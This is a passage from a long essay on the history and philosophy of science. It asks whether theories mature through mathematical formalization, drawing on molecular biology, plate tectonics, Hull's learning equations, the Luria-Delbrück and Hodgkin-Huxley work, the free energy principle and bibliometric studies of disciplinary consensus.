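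Crick and his colleagues also tried mathematics, with less success. Four bases can form 64 groups of three, but there are only 20 amino acids. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel asked what determines where each group of three begins. They supposed that only some groups have a meaning, chosen so that reading from the wrong starting point always gives nonsense. That rules out AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU, because a row of identical letters looks the same from any starting point. The other 60 fall into 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, whose members turn into one another when the starting point shifts. Only one group from each set can have a meaning, which gives exactly 20. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract RNA made only of U, and it produced chains of the amino acid phenylalanine. This showed that UUU has a meaning, so the code was wrong despite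 its elegance.

The operon shows how far biologists could get with verbal reasoning. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes for using lactose only when lactose or a similar sugar is present. Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) proposed in *L'opéron* that a regulatory gene produces a repressor, which keeps a group of neighbouring genes switched off by acting on a nearby stretch of DNA, the operator. The repressor can move through the cell, so one working copy of the regulatory gene can control lactose genes anywhere in it, whereas the operator can affect only the genes on its own piece of DNA because it produces nothing.

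This led to a prediction about bacteria with two sets of lactose genes. If one operator no longer responds to the repressor, the genes beside it should stay on without sugar, while the other set stays off. Jacob and colleagues bred such bacteria, using a defective version of one enzyme as a label to tell which set was working, and found what they had predicted. Their results are percentages of normal enzyme levels, but the argument depends only on whether a set of genes makes an appreciable amount of enzyme without sugar or almost none.

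Part of the original operon theory was wrong. According to an online bibliography's entry on *L'opéron*, Jacob and his colleague Jacques Monod expected every operon to work through a repressor, but biologists later found genes that need something to switch them on, and further controls at later stages. Biologists made these corrections in words and diagrams too.

So base pairing and the central dogma are informally final. The operon is too as an account of the lactose genes, but not as a theory of all gene regulation. Biologists need equations to calculate how much enzyme a bacterium makes at a given sugar level, and Luria and Delbrück needed statistics in 1943 to show that bacteria mutate before they are exposed to a virus, but neither calculation is part of the core described here.

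### Parts and categories

The central dogma and the operon are clearly theories, but they contain nothing like Newton's laws. In his dissertation, *Formal Biology and Compositional Biology as Two Kinds of Biological Theorizing* (2003), the philosopher Rasmus Winther distinguishes formal biology, which relates measurable quantities through mathematical laws, from compositional biology, which explains a whole by its parts. He counts population genetics as formal and molecular genetics, to which both theories belong, as compositional.

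*Parts and theories in compositional biology* (Winther, 2006) describes how such explanations work. A biologist lists the parts, says what each can do and how they are arranged, and from this accounts for what the whole can do. In the developing wing of a fly, for example, cells at the back release a protein called Hedgehog but can't respond to it. Their neighbours at the front respond by making a second protein, which spreads further and sets up the front-to-back axis of the wing. This explanation uses no general law about wings, but a biologist can work out from it what should happen if the back cells stopped releasing Hedgehog.

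The choice of parts is also part of the theory. An anatomist of the 1940s divided an animal into muscles and bones by cutting along the white lines of tissue between them. Later biologists who studied how animals move and feed divided the activity instead. They split chewing into five stages, from the first slow opening of the jaw to the final power stroke, and grouped the muscles, bones and nerves that act in each. They took this cycle to be ancestral for four-limbed animals, so any departure from it, such as a chameleon's shooting tongue, needs an explanation. Winther uses such cases to answer the charge that this kind of biology is mere "stamp-collecting", and *Part-whole science* (Winther 2011) argues that different ways of dividing the same limb can complement one another.

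Winther's description fits the work of Cajal and Jacob well. It fits Koch's less well, because Koch could show that a bacillus causes tuberculosis but could not say how.

Another philosopher of biology, Leonelli (2012), goes further in *Classificatory Theory in Biology*, arguing that some systems for classifying data are themselves theories. Her main example is the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary of carefully defined terms that biologists use to label what genes do in flies, worms, mice, plants and other organisms. To define "gametogenesis", the making of eggs and sperm, the curators had to find wording that fitted both plants and animals, and the resulting definition stated knowledge that had been scattered across several fields. Leonelli doesn't claim this for every classification, since a botanist who uses a manual to name a flower is applying categories that somebody else has already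 worked out.

She argues that these systems do several things that theories do. They generalize across species, though not across all of nature. They unify by giving one label to similar processes in different organisms. They can also explain, since one can answer how gametogenesis works by quoting its definition. This last claim is the weakest, because the definition explains only as much of the process as other biologists have already discovered.

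Leonelli calls this work formalizing, and by the broad definition it is. Relations such as "is a kind of" and "is part of" link the terms, so a computer can infer, without any knowledge of biology, that a gene involved in one type of DNA repair is involved in DNA repair. The whole system is a graph in the mathematical sense, as are the chemists' structural formulas. But the curators spend their effort deciding what the terms should mean, and theorems about graphs don't help them with that.

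### Plate tectonics

Of these theories, plate tectonics is the hardest to describe as having matured without mathematics. Its central claim is that the Earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates that move. New sea floor forms where plates separate, old sea floor sinks where they meet, and most earthquakes happen along their edges.

Alfred Wegener argued from 1912, mainly in words and maps, that continents move. His evidence included the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, and the matching fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists were unconvinced, partly because the physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Jeffreys was right about those forces, but he mistakenly concluded that continents don't move.

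Opinion changed quickly in the 1960s. Harry Hess proposed that the sea floor spreads outward from mid-ocean ridges. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw how to test this. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. A spreading sea floor should therefore carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, in the same pattern on both sides. Simple multiplication gives their widths. The last reversal happened about 780,000 years ago, so if the floor moves away from a ridge at 4 centimetres a year, the edge of the central stripe should lie about 31 kilometres from the crest on each side. In 1966 geophysicists published a profile from the South Pacific that was so symmetrical that it persuaded many doubters.

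In 1965 J. Tuzo Wilson made another successful prediction that needed no numbers. Ocean ridges often consist of offset pieces joined by faults that run crosswise. Suppose that a ridge runs north to south and that its northern piece lies further west than its southern piece. If a fault had simply broken one long ridge, the rock on the northern side of the fault would have slid west. Wilson pointed out that if new sea floor spreads from both pieces, the rock on the northern side must slide east in the stretch between them. Readers could check this by cutting up a sheet of paper. Two years later Lynn Sykes examined records of earthquakes on such faults and found that the rock had moved as Wilson predicted.

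If the story ended there, one could argue that the theory was informal and that its supporters had merely measured things to test it. But in 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, worked out what it means for a plate to be rigid. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler's, any movement of a rigid piece of a sphere's surface is a rotation about some axis through the centre. The point where the axis comes out is the pole of the rotation, and the speed v of any place on the plate is

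v = ω × R × sin θ

where ω is the rate of rotation, R is the radius of the Earth and θ is the angle between the place and the pole. A place 30 degrees from the pole moves half as fast as one 90 degrees away. Faults like Wilson's must run along circles around the pole. Morgan checked both patterns in the Atlantic, and they fitted.

Rotations also add up. If geophysicists know how plate B moves relative to A, and how C moves relative to B, then

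rotation of C relative to A = rotation of C relative to B + rotation of B relative to A

where each rotation is an arrow along its axis, with a length that gives the rate. In this way they could use the stripes in the Atlantic to calculate how Africa moves relative to Europe, although the two meet in the Mediterranean, where there is no such ridge to measure. No map or verbal description would have given them the answer.

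Plate tectonics, which most geologists had accepted by about 1970, had mathematics at its core from the start, so it isn't an example of a theory that matured informally. One can say in plain English that plates are rigid, but checking whether they are requires calculating rotations. A geology teacher can explain Japan's earthquakes with a map and an arrow. But the claim that can be made in words alone, that continents move, is roughly what Wegener had said, and in fifty years it hadn't persuaded most geologists.

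### What physics and measurement contributed

Someone who thinks that every mature science needs mathematics can still argue that the other theories borrowed their mathematics. Koch used lenses and a condenser that Ernst Abbe had designed using a mathematical theory of the microscope. Watson and Crick relied on X-ray photographs of DNA, which they could interpret because Crick had recently helped calculate the pattern a helix produces.

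Applied to germ theory, this objection confuses the theory with the tools used to test it. Physicists have since replaced the theory of light that Abbe used to design microscopes, but bacteriologists did not have to revise their account of tuberculosis as a result. Cajal's work depended even less on mathematics. He used a stain that Golgi had found by trial and error, and it is still unclear why it marks so few cells.

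The objection is stronger for the double helix, because chemistry is part of what Watson and Crick claimed. The bases pair because their shapes fit and weak bonds hold them together. Watson found the pairs by moving cardboard cutouts of the bases, but he could make the cutouts only because chemists had measured the lengths and angles of the bonds, and he had the wrong forms until the chemist Jerry Donohue corrected him. Molecular genetics may well have reached its final form without being formalized and still have needed formalized neighbouring sciences to get started. A young field without such neighbours can't count on doing as well.

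The other objection is that these theories matured mainly through measurement. That is partly true of DNA. Erwin Chargaff had found about as much A as T and about as much G as C, and these ratios were evidence for how the bases pair. But in the history of germ theory, the best measurements came early and persuaded few people. In 1854 John Snow compared London houses supplied by two water companies. He counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that drew its water from a polluted part of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the other. An official committee still rejected his theory the next year, whereas Koch later won over much of his profession by showing them stained bacteria, visible as blue rods on a brown background.

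In 1961, Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a detailed map of the magnetic stripes off the west coast of North America. Geophysicists could see that the pattern was remarkably regular, but nobody could explain it until Vine, Matthews and Morley combined it with Hess's idea of a spreading sea floor, which Hess had presented as "geopoetry".

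## When formal theory failed and when it paid

Plate tectonics needed mathematics and germ theory didn't, but neither case shows whether mathematics is enough to make a field mature. Shou, Bergstrom and colleagues (2015), in *Theory, models and biology*, grant that a theory can be useful without a mathematical model, but they call developing one "a hallmark of a maturing theory". Their examples include Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück's work on mutation in bacteria and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, two of the best-known successes of twentieth-century biology. But a list of successes can't show how reliable the hallmark is. In the same decades, the embryologist Joseph Woodger, the psychologist Clark Hull and the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky built formal theories at least as ambitious, which scientists later abandoned.

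### Woodger's axioms for biology

In 1926 Woodger went to Vienna to learn how to transplant tissue in worms. The worms proved unsuitable, so he spent most of his time discussing the foundations of biology. In *Rethinking Woodger’s Legacy in the Philosophy of Biology*, Nicholson and Gawne (2014) describe how he came to see biology as diverging branches with no general theory to unite them. In a 1930 letter he complained that nobody had tried to do for biology what Galileo had done for physics.

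His answer was *The Axiomatic Method in Biology* (1937). Woodger took the symbolic logic that Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had developed for mathematics and added ten undefined biological terms, with axioms about them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Woodger, Joseph Henry (1894–1981)*, he could then specify precisely what gametes, zygotes and "cell hierarchies" are. A cell hierarchy is a family tree of cells. Write x D y for "x divides, and y is one of the resulting cells". In simplified notation, D forms a hierarchy if:

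x D z and y D z together imply x = y.
Exactly one cell, the first, has no parent under D.
Every other cell descends from the first in a finite number of steps.

The first condition means that no cell has two parents. Two cells fuse to make a fertilized egg, so the egg has to start a new hierarchy.

This is correct, but embryologists already knew it. A theory without numbers can still make claims that could prove false, as Crick's central dogma did, but Woodger mostly spelled out what biologists already meant, which gave them nothing new to test. Suppes adds in *Axiomatic Methods in Science* that this style suits few sciences because most theories assume a great deal of mathematics, which is hopelessly awkward to rebuild in elementary logic. Woodger avoided the problem by choosing concepts that involve no measurement.

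Woodger's axioms impressed some philosophers. Michael Ruse noted in 1975 that one of them had said biology must be axiomatized to stand on its own, and that classical genetics was the only part anyone had fully axiomatized, thanks to Woodger. Ruse himself proposed to "draw a decent veil over a biological dead-end". By then geneticists had worked out the double helix, the genetic code and the operon without Woodger's axioms.

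Nicholson and Gawne reply that many of Woodger's critics repeated one another without reading him, and that he worked on the axioms for only part of his career. Carnap developed Woodger's treatment of parts and wholes, and Willi Hennig, who founded the modern method of classifying species by descent, drew on Woodger's definition of a hierarchy. Evolving Thoughts' *The ontology of biology 2* mentions that Mary Williams tried to axiomatize evolutionary theory in 1970. Woodger may have been working on a problem that few biologists had until they built databases such as the Gene Ontology.

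### Hull's equations for learning

Hull, who worked at Yale, built his formal theories to explain experimental results. In 1940 he and five colleagues published a theory of how people memorize lists of nonsense syllables, with postulates stated in both symbolic logic and English. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he set out sixteen postulates about learning in general, supported mainly by experiments on rats. He hoped that psychologists would eventually deduce all mammalian behaviour, including human social life, from postulates like these.

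Two of his ideas, in simplified form, are

H = M × (1 − e^(−iN))
E = D × H

where H is the strength of a habit after N rewarded trials, M is the most it can reach, i sets the speed of learning, D is a drive such as hunger, and E is the animal's tendency to respond. If each reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap between H and M, the habit reaches 65 per cent of its maximum after ten trials. Because D multiplies H, a well-trained rat with no drive does nothing.

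For a while this looked like the start of a mature science. By one colleague's count, about 70 per cent of the papers on learning and motivation in two leading American journals in the 1940s referred to Hull. But nobody could observe H or D, only what the rat did. Hull had estimated many of his constants from a few experiments, and he had little reason to expect the same values in a different apparatus.

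Researchers also kept getting results that were hard to reconcile with the theory. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food in it. When they put food at the end on the eleventh day, the rats almost immediately did as well as rats that had found food there from the start. Leo Crespi found in 1942 that rats quickly ran faster or slower when he changed the size of the reward, which a slowly growing habit can't explain. Hull then added another factor, K, for the attraction of the reward, so that E = D × K × H. The change was reasonable, but it gave him one more quantity to adjust. In 1954, two years after Hull's death, the psychologist Sigmund Koch published a long critique showing that many of the theory's quantities were only loosely tied to anything measurable. Psychologists turned to smaller models and soon to other questions.

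One piece of the system survived. In Hull's first equation, each trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a habit and its maximum. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner kept this idea, but made all the signals present on a trial share one gap:

change in V = rate × (λ − total V of all signals present)

Here V is how strongly an animal associates a signal with, say, a shock, and λ is the most that the shock can support. Leon Kamin had taught rats that a noise meant a shock, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned almost nothing about the light. They should have learned about it as usual if each signal had its own gap between V and λ, but not if the signals shared one gap that the noise had already closed. Neuroscientists later found brain cells whose firing follows something like this gap, so the equation became more useful to psychologists after they had given up the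 theory it came from.

### Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

Rashevsky, who trained as a physicist in Kyiv and later worked in Chicago, wanted a mathematical biology that would serve experimental biologists as theoretical physics serves experimental physicists. One of his models concerned the electric currents that make a nerve fire. Suppose that a current I affects two quantities in the nerve, an exciting factor x and an inhibiting factor y:

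change in x per second = A × I − a × (x − x₀)
change in y per second = B × I − b × (y − y₀)

The nerve fires when x exceeds y. At rest x is smaller than y, but it reacts faster. A sudden current therefore pushes x above y before y can catch up, whereas a current that rises slowly enough never pushes x above y. A current in the opposite direction lowers both. When it stops, x recovers first and overtakes y, so the nerve fires just as the current ends. Physiologists had observed both effects, and two short equations account for them.

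The British physiologist A. V. Hill published a similar theory in 1936, which helped physiologists measure how fast nerves adapt to a current. But nobody knew what x and y were. Many other pairs of quantities would have fitted the same observations, and the equations gave experimenters little help in looking for the right ones.

Biologists were less patient with Rashevsky's theory of cell division, which began with a perfectly spherical cell. At a meeting in 1934, the geneticist Charles Davenport remarked that spherical cells weren't the most common kind. Rashevsky could fairly answer that physicists also start with spheres. But Galileo supported his idealized account of falling bodies with measurements of real ones, and Rashevsky rarely provided measurements for his theories.

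Biologists ignored most of Rashevsky's calculations, but he was more successful at founding institutions, which gave mathematicians interested in biology somewhere to work. The journal he started in 1939 still exists, as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*. In 1943 it published McCulloch and Pitts's paper on networks of idealized neurons. Pitts had learned much of his mathematical biology in Rashevsky's circle.

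### Jackpots in bacteria

When a bacteriologist adds a virus to a culture of *E. coli*, nearly all the bacteria die, but a few survive and have resistant offspring. Some researchers thought contact with the virus made the survivors resistant. Others thought the survivors were mutants that had already been resistant. Nobody could check in advance, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to add the virus.

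Luria first tried to measure whether the share of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as it should if mutants accumulate. His counts varied so much that they seemed worthless. Then, at a faculty dance in February 1943, he watched a colleague lose dime after dime in a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. He realized the variation itself could decide the question. In *Mutations of bacteria from virus sensitivity to virus resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) worked out what each hypothesis predicts.

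If the virus causes resistance, each bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The number of survivors then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

If mutations come first, their timing matters. Suppose that a culture grows to N bacteria by repeated doubling, and that each bacterium has a small chance a of mutating in each generation. At k generations before the end there are N / 2ᵏ bacteria, so on average a × N / 2ᵏ of them mutate. Each of these mutants has 2ᵏ resistant descendants by the end. The average number of resistant bacteria that come from that generation is

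(a × N / 2ᵏ) × 2ᵏ = a × N

This is the same for every generation, because early mutations are rare but leave large families. The variance behaves differently. The number of mutations follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also a × N / 2ᵏ. But multiplying a quantity by 2ᵏ multiplies its variance by the square of 2ᵏ, which gives

(a × N / 2ᵏ) × 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = a × N × 2ᵏ

The variance therefore doubles with each generation back in time. Over g generations the means add up to g × a × N and the variances to almost 2ᵍ × a × N, so the variance is about 2ᵍ / g times the mean. For ten generations this ratio is about 100. In practice it is smaller, because a couple of dozen cultures are unlikely to include one with a mutation in the first few generations. Luria and Delbrück corrected for this and still expected a ratio far above one.

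As a check on his method, Luria took ten samples from a single culture. They had a mean of 16.7 resistant bacteria and a variance of 15, and the two should be about equal if only the sampling is random. Then he sampled twenty cultures grown separately. The mean was 11.35 and the variance was 694, about 60 times the mean. Eleven of the twenty samples contained no resistant bacteria, and one contained 107.

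The mutation theory didn't fit the data perfectly. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) should have been about 0.3 times the mean if the virus caused resistance, and 0.94 times if mutations came first. It was 2.3 times the mean. Luria and Delbrück suggested that bacteria might mutate more often while they are growing fast, which would favour early mutations and large families. Whether or not that was right, those who thought the virus caused resistance had no explanation for a figure so far above 0.3.

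They also used the mathematics to calculate the mutation rate. If the average culture has m mutations, a fraction e^(−m) of cultures should have none. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, which makes m about 1.1, or roughly one mutation for every 220 million bacteria in the final culture. Microbiologists still use this method. *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages*, for example, applies it to cultures in the wells of a plastic plate.

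The experiment proved less than people often claim. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbruck, revisited*, reanalysed the data and agreed that mutation explains them better than acquired resistance does. But the data don't exclude a mixture of the two, which nobody had tested in 1943. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that about half of all bacteria are thought to have CRISPR systems, which let them acquire heritable resistance when they encounter a virus. Luria's strain happened to have no working CRISPR system. He and Delbrück claimed to have settled only their own case.

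The question could also be settled without mathematics. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg pressed a piece of velvet onto a plate of bacterial colonies and used it to copy them onto several plates covered with virus. Resistant colonies appeared in the same places on each plate, so the original colonies in those places must already have contained resistant bacteria. Anyone can follow this argument without statistics, but it came nine years after the mathematical one. Researchers now use the two methods together. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* reports both in a similar dispute about whether starvation causes certain mutations or only reveals them.

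### The speed of a nerve impulse

Physiologists already had two rival accounts of the nerve impulse in the 1930s, and these too predicted different numbers. The inside of a resting nerve fibre is electrically negative. Julius Bernstein had proposed that during an impulse the membrane briefly lets all ions through, which would make the voltage across it fall to about zero. In 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley put an electrode inside a squid's giant nerve fibre and found that the voltage overshot zero by about 40 millivolts. By the end of the 1940s physiologists had a better account, in which sodium ions rush in and make the inside positive, then potassium ions flow out and restore the resting voltage. The current sets off the next stretch of fibre.

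That explains an impulse in words, but we can't work out from the words how fast the impulse travels, how strong a stimulus must be to start one, or even whether there will be one. A rise in voltage lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further, but it also shuts off the sodium a moment later and lets potassium out. Depending on the rates of these processes, the result could be a full impulse or a small rise in voltage that dies away.

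Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, treated the membrane as an electrical circuit:

current = C × (change in V per second) + G₁n⁴(V − V₁) + G₂m³h(V − V₂) + G₃(V − V₃)

V is the voltage across the membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The next terms are the flows of potassium, sodium, and a small leak of other ions. Each flow stops when V reaches the value V₁, V₂ or V₃ at which its ions are in balance. The constants G₁, G₂ and G₃ set the upper limit on how easily the ions in each flow can cross. The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1, and each follows its own equation, with rates that depend on the voltage.

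To measure the rates, Hodgkin and Huxley used electronics to hold the voltage fixed, which removes the first term and leaves only the current carried by ions. They did this at many voltages and with different amounts of sodium outside the fibre. Then they calculated how the same membrane would behave with the voltage free to change, without adjusting any constant to fit the answer.

To find the speed, they had to guess it, put the guess into the equations and follow the voltage step by step. If the guess was too slow or too fast, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity. Only one speed, 18.8 metres per second, made the voltage rise, fall and return to rest as it does in a real impulse. The speed they measured in the fibre was 21.2. The equations also gave roughly the right shape of the impulse, the right threshold, and the short period after an impulse when the nerve can't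 fire again.

Hodgkin and Huxley also explained why a nerve fires when a reverse current stops. Rashevsky's equations had explained this using two variables, x and y, but Hodgkin and Huxley used flows of sodium and potassium that they had measured. The reverse current makes it harder for potassium to leave the nerve and lifts a block on sodium entering. Both effects last for a moment after the current stops, so more sodium enters than potassium leaves, and the nerve fires.

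Calculation also led Hodgkin and Huxley to reject one of their own ideas. They had first supposed that negatively charged carrier molecules moved sodium across the membrane. They calculated that, if so, a drop in the resting voltage would cause a large outward current before the inward one, but they saw no sign of this early outward current.

Hodgkin and Huxley made modest claims for their equations. They wrote that very different equations would probably have predicted the nerve impulse just as well, and that the success of their own was no evidence for any particular mechanism in the membrane. They raised n, the variable that determines potassium conductance, to the fourth power because that fitted well enough, and thought a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better. The equations also predicted too large an exchange of potassium, which they could not satisfactorily explain. According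 to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, their 1952 papers never mention ion channels, the pores through which the ions pass. Biologists later established that these channels exist, partly because they knew by then how such pores would have to behave.

### Predictions that someone could check

All five theories were rigorous by the standards of their fields, so rigour can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Goldstein (2018), in *Are theoretical results ‘Results’?*, says that physicists value models because well-defined assumptions lead to precise outcomes, but Hull's and Rashevsky's theories also had well-defined assumptions that led to precise outcomes.

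Luria, by contrast, began with a dispute that people already understood in words. Nobody had noticed that each side's hypothesis implied a different value for a number he could measure within days. Hodgkin and Huxley also had rival accounts to choose between at each stage, and a fibre thick enough to put an electrode in. Hardly anyone disagreed with Woodger's definitions, so he had no rival account to consider. Rashevsky had several, but couldn't measure the quantities that would have decided between them.

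Hull is the hardest case for this explanation. He had a prominent rival in Tolman, and rats' running times were easy to measure. But Tolman's theory was mostly verbal and gave few numbers to compare with Hull's, and Hull could change his constants or add new ones when a result went against him. Hodgkin and Huxley, by contrast, took their constants from one kind of experiment and used them to predict the results of another, which was probably as important as having a rival.

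By this standard, a formal theory can be useful even if it's wrong. A single experiment refuted Crick's mistaken genetic code of 1957, so it wasted far less time than Hull's system did.

Five cases are too few to show how often formal theories succeed, but they are enough to refute the claim that formalization is sufficient for maturity. They also suggest asking of a new formal theory which measurement would come out differently if a rival theory were right.

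### The free energy principle

It's a good question to ask about the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. He began with the brain and later extended the principle to every living thing, and to anything else that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. Any such thing, he argues, behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called variational free energy:

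F = −log p(s) + D

Here s is what the system senses, and p(s) is the probability of s under a statistical model of the world that the system embodies. The first term, called surprise, is large when s is improbable. D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of s differ from the best ones it could have, and is never negative. Suppose a lizard's model gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.01 to feeling cold. Using natural logarithms, the surprise is about 0.1 when the lizard is warm and 4.6 when it's cold. The lizard can lower D by correcting its beliefs, which is perception, or lower the surprise by moving into the sun, which is action.

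Critics of the free energy principle asked early on why animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to them. Friston and his colleagues answered that an animal like us doesn't expect to spend its life in a dark room, so being in one is surprising. That answer is consistent, but it shows how flexible the principle is. If a lizard stays on a cold rock, a theorist can give it a model in which cold is probable, without changing the principle. Hull had to add a new factor to his equation when a rat did something he hadn't predicted.

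Friston accepts that the free energy principle can't be falsified. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which predicts nothing until a physicist specifies the forces in a particular system. The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that the free energy principle is best understood as mathematics with no empirical content of its own, and that this is not a flaw. Critics think its supporters claim more than this. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that supporters treat a Markov blanket, which is a statistical boundary in a model, as a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. In the same year, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied simple, exactly solvable systems and found that the assumptions behind the principle held only in a narrow range of cases. Friston and his colleagues have since restated the principle in a form that describes whole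 paths through time.

The comparison with least action is fair, but it sets a high standard. Physicists who specify the wrong forces soon get wrong numbers, and they have specified the right ones many times. Friston's supporters have begun to do similar work. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues grew rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them with mixed signals from two hidden sources. The neurons came to respond to one source or the other, and a model fitted to their early activity predicted fairly well how their connections would change later. In 2025 Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead published a method for finding Markov blankets in data, which partly answers the complaint about boundaries. The company VERSES, where Friston was chief scientist, used his ideas in a program that learned simple video games from only 10,000 steps of play each.

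These results are evidence for particular models and methods, which other researchers can compare with rivals. The results don't bear on whether everything that persists minimizes free energy. If the neurons in the dish had changed in some other way, Isomura and his colleagues would have had to give up their model of those neurons, but they could have kept the free energy principle and looked for another model.

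## Whether more mathematical disciplines agree more

Finding out whether mathematical fields usually mature further than others requires comparing many disciplines, because a handful of theories, however well chosen, can't show a general pattern. Researchers who have tried this have mostly used agreement as the sign of maturity.

The ranking these studies test dates from the 1830s, when the French philosopher Auguste Comte ordered the sciences from the simple and general to the complex and particular: mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, physiology and finally sociology. He thought each science depended on the ones before it and that the later ones came closer to human passions, so he expected them to develop later. Comte explained this order by subject matter. He didn't think sociologists could catch up by borrowing equations, and he was hostile to applying probability theory to society.

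In a 1966 talk to medical librarians, published the next year, the American sociologist Norman Storer said that mathematics is much of what makes a science "hard". *Hard science, soft science* (Shapin, 2022) recounts his argument that scientists who share mathematical tools also share clear rules for judging each other's work. They can therefore easily detect errors and sloppy thinking, which keeps dissent under control. Storer argued that sociologists lack such tools and may end up judging work by its style or its relevance to common values.

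Storer also counted the tables, graphs and equations in leading journals. He classed physics, chemistry and biochemistry as hard, botany, zoology and economics as medium-hard, and sociology, psychology and political science as soft, and found that their use changed gradually from the hard fields to the soft ones. But tables and graphs show only that a field is quantitative, not that it is formalized. He also assumed in advance which fields were hard, and didn't measure how much the people in each field agreed.

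### The labels "hard" and "soft"

The earliest use Shapin found of "hard" and "soft" in their modern sense is from 1945, when the engineer Gano Dunn called the mathematical, physical and biological sciences hard because they predict results exactly, and anthropology, economics and history soft because they don't. The terms became common in print only after about 1960. People who used them applied many criteria, including experiments, precision, objectivity and speed of progress, and Shapin finds little coherence among these criteria.

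He traces the spread of the labels largely to arguments about money. In 1938 American social scientists received almost a quarter of federal research funds. After the war, leading physicists and conservative politicians opposed giving them a share of the planned National Science Foundation's budget, and the 1950 law that created the foundation did not name the social sciences, mentioning only "other sciences". Some opponents had reasons that had little to do with method, such as the Southern senators who disliked what they saw as social scientists' campaign against segregation.

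People had reasons to call physics hard and sociology soft whether or not physicists agree more, so ranking physics first isn't enough to confirm a measure of agreement. The ranking may still be right.

### Textbooks and the research front

The sociologist Stephen Cole's 1983 paper *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* distinguishes a discipline's core, the knowledge in its textbooks, from its research front, where people produce new results. As expected, Cole found that physics has a larger and more solid core than sociology, and that physics textbooks are consistent with one another. At the research front, he found no systematic difference between sciences at the top and bottom of the hierarchy, either in how much researchers agreed or in how quickly they took up new ideas.

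Some of his evidence came from reviewers of National Science Foundation grant applications. Two years earlier, he and two colleagues had sent 150 applications in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics to a second set of reviewers. The second set's reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions.

This is a problem for Storer. If mathematics produces agreement by exposing mistakes, it should do so at the research frontier, where nobody has found the mistakes yet. Storer could answer that grant reviewers mostly judge which work is promising, and they can't calculate that. Still, the difference Cole did find was in how much new work eventually reaches the core. In 1994 he suggested that so little sociology gets there because social phenomena keep changing and sociologists' judgments are more open to ideology, and neither reason is a lack of mathematics.

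### Measuring agreement from papers

In 1970 the historian Derek de Solla Price proposed identifying hard sciences by the share of their references that are to work from the previous five years. Journals in physics and biochemistry scored around 60 to 70 per cent, and American sociology journals about 40 to 45. But a field whose literature grows by 10 per cent a year has published about 39 per cent of it in the last five years, so its researchers would score about 39 per cent even if they picked references at random. At 5 per cent growth they would score about 22. Cole and two colleagues found in the 1970s that differences in growth accounted for Price's results.

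*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) reports a much larger test that uses several measures at once. It covers 28,893 papers from 12 disciplines, all published in January 2012 or in a journal's first issue of that year. Fanelli and Glänzel reasoned that researchers who agree on the basics have less to explain and defend. They expected these researchers to write shorter papers with more authors, and to cite fewer books and fewer older works. They also expected two papers on the same problem to cite many of the same sources. Because the papers appeared at almost the same time, their authors could hardly have copied each other's references.

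With a few exceptions, the biological sciences fell between the physical and the social sciences on every measure. Papers in physics, astronomy and chemistry shared many references with a few other papers, as one would expect if researchers in these fields work in clusters on well-defined problems. Social science papers were more likely to share references with papers scattered across the sample. Fanelli and Glänzel conclude that hardness is a matter of degree. They reject both a sharp divide between natural and social science and the view that disciplines have no order.

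They had chosen measures that earlier studies had linked to consensus or had found to separate natural from social science, so it is no surprise that physics and sociology came out at opposite ends. Biology's position is better evidence, because the choice of measures did not determine it in advance.

None of the measures counts equations, and mathematics itself fits the pattern poorly. Mathematicians tend to work alone or in small teams, write long papers and cite old ones, all of which the measures treat as signs of a soft field. When Fanelli and Glänzel extended the test to mathematics and the humanities, the effects of team size and recent references both shrank to about a fifth of their earlier size. Yet mathematicians agree on what they have proved more firmly than researchers in other fields agree on their findings. The measures must therefore reflect something besides agreement, such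 as the cost of equipment or the habits of journals. Fanelli and Glänzel accept that habit plays a part, but they argue that nobody consciously controls how thousands of papers share references.

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, looked at the words instead. They sampled 167,959 articles published between 1991 and 2011 in eight disciplines, and analysed the titles and abstracts. If researchers agree on theories and methods, they reasoned, a few words should make up much of what they write. Their measure is

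consensus = 1 − (entropy of the words) / (highest possible entropy)

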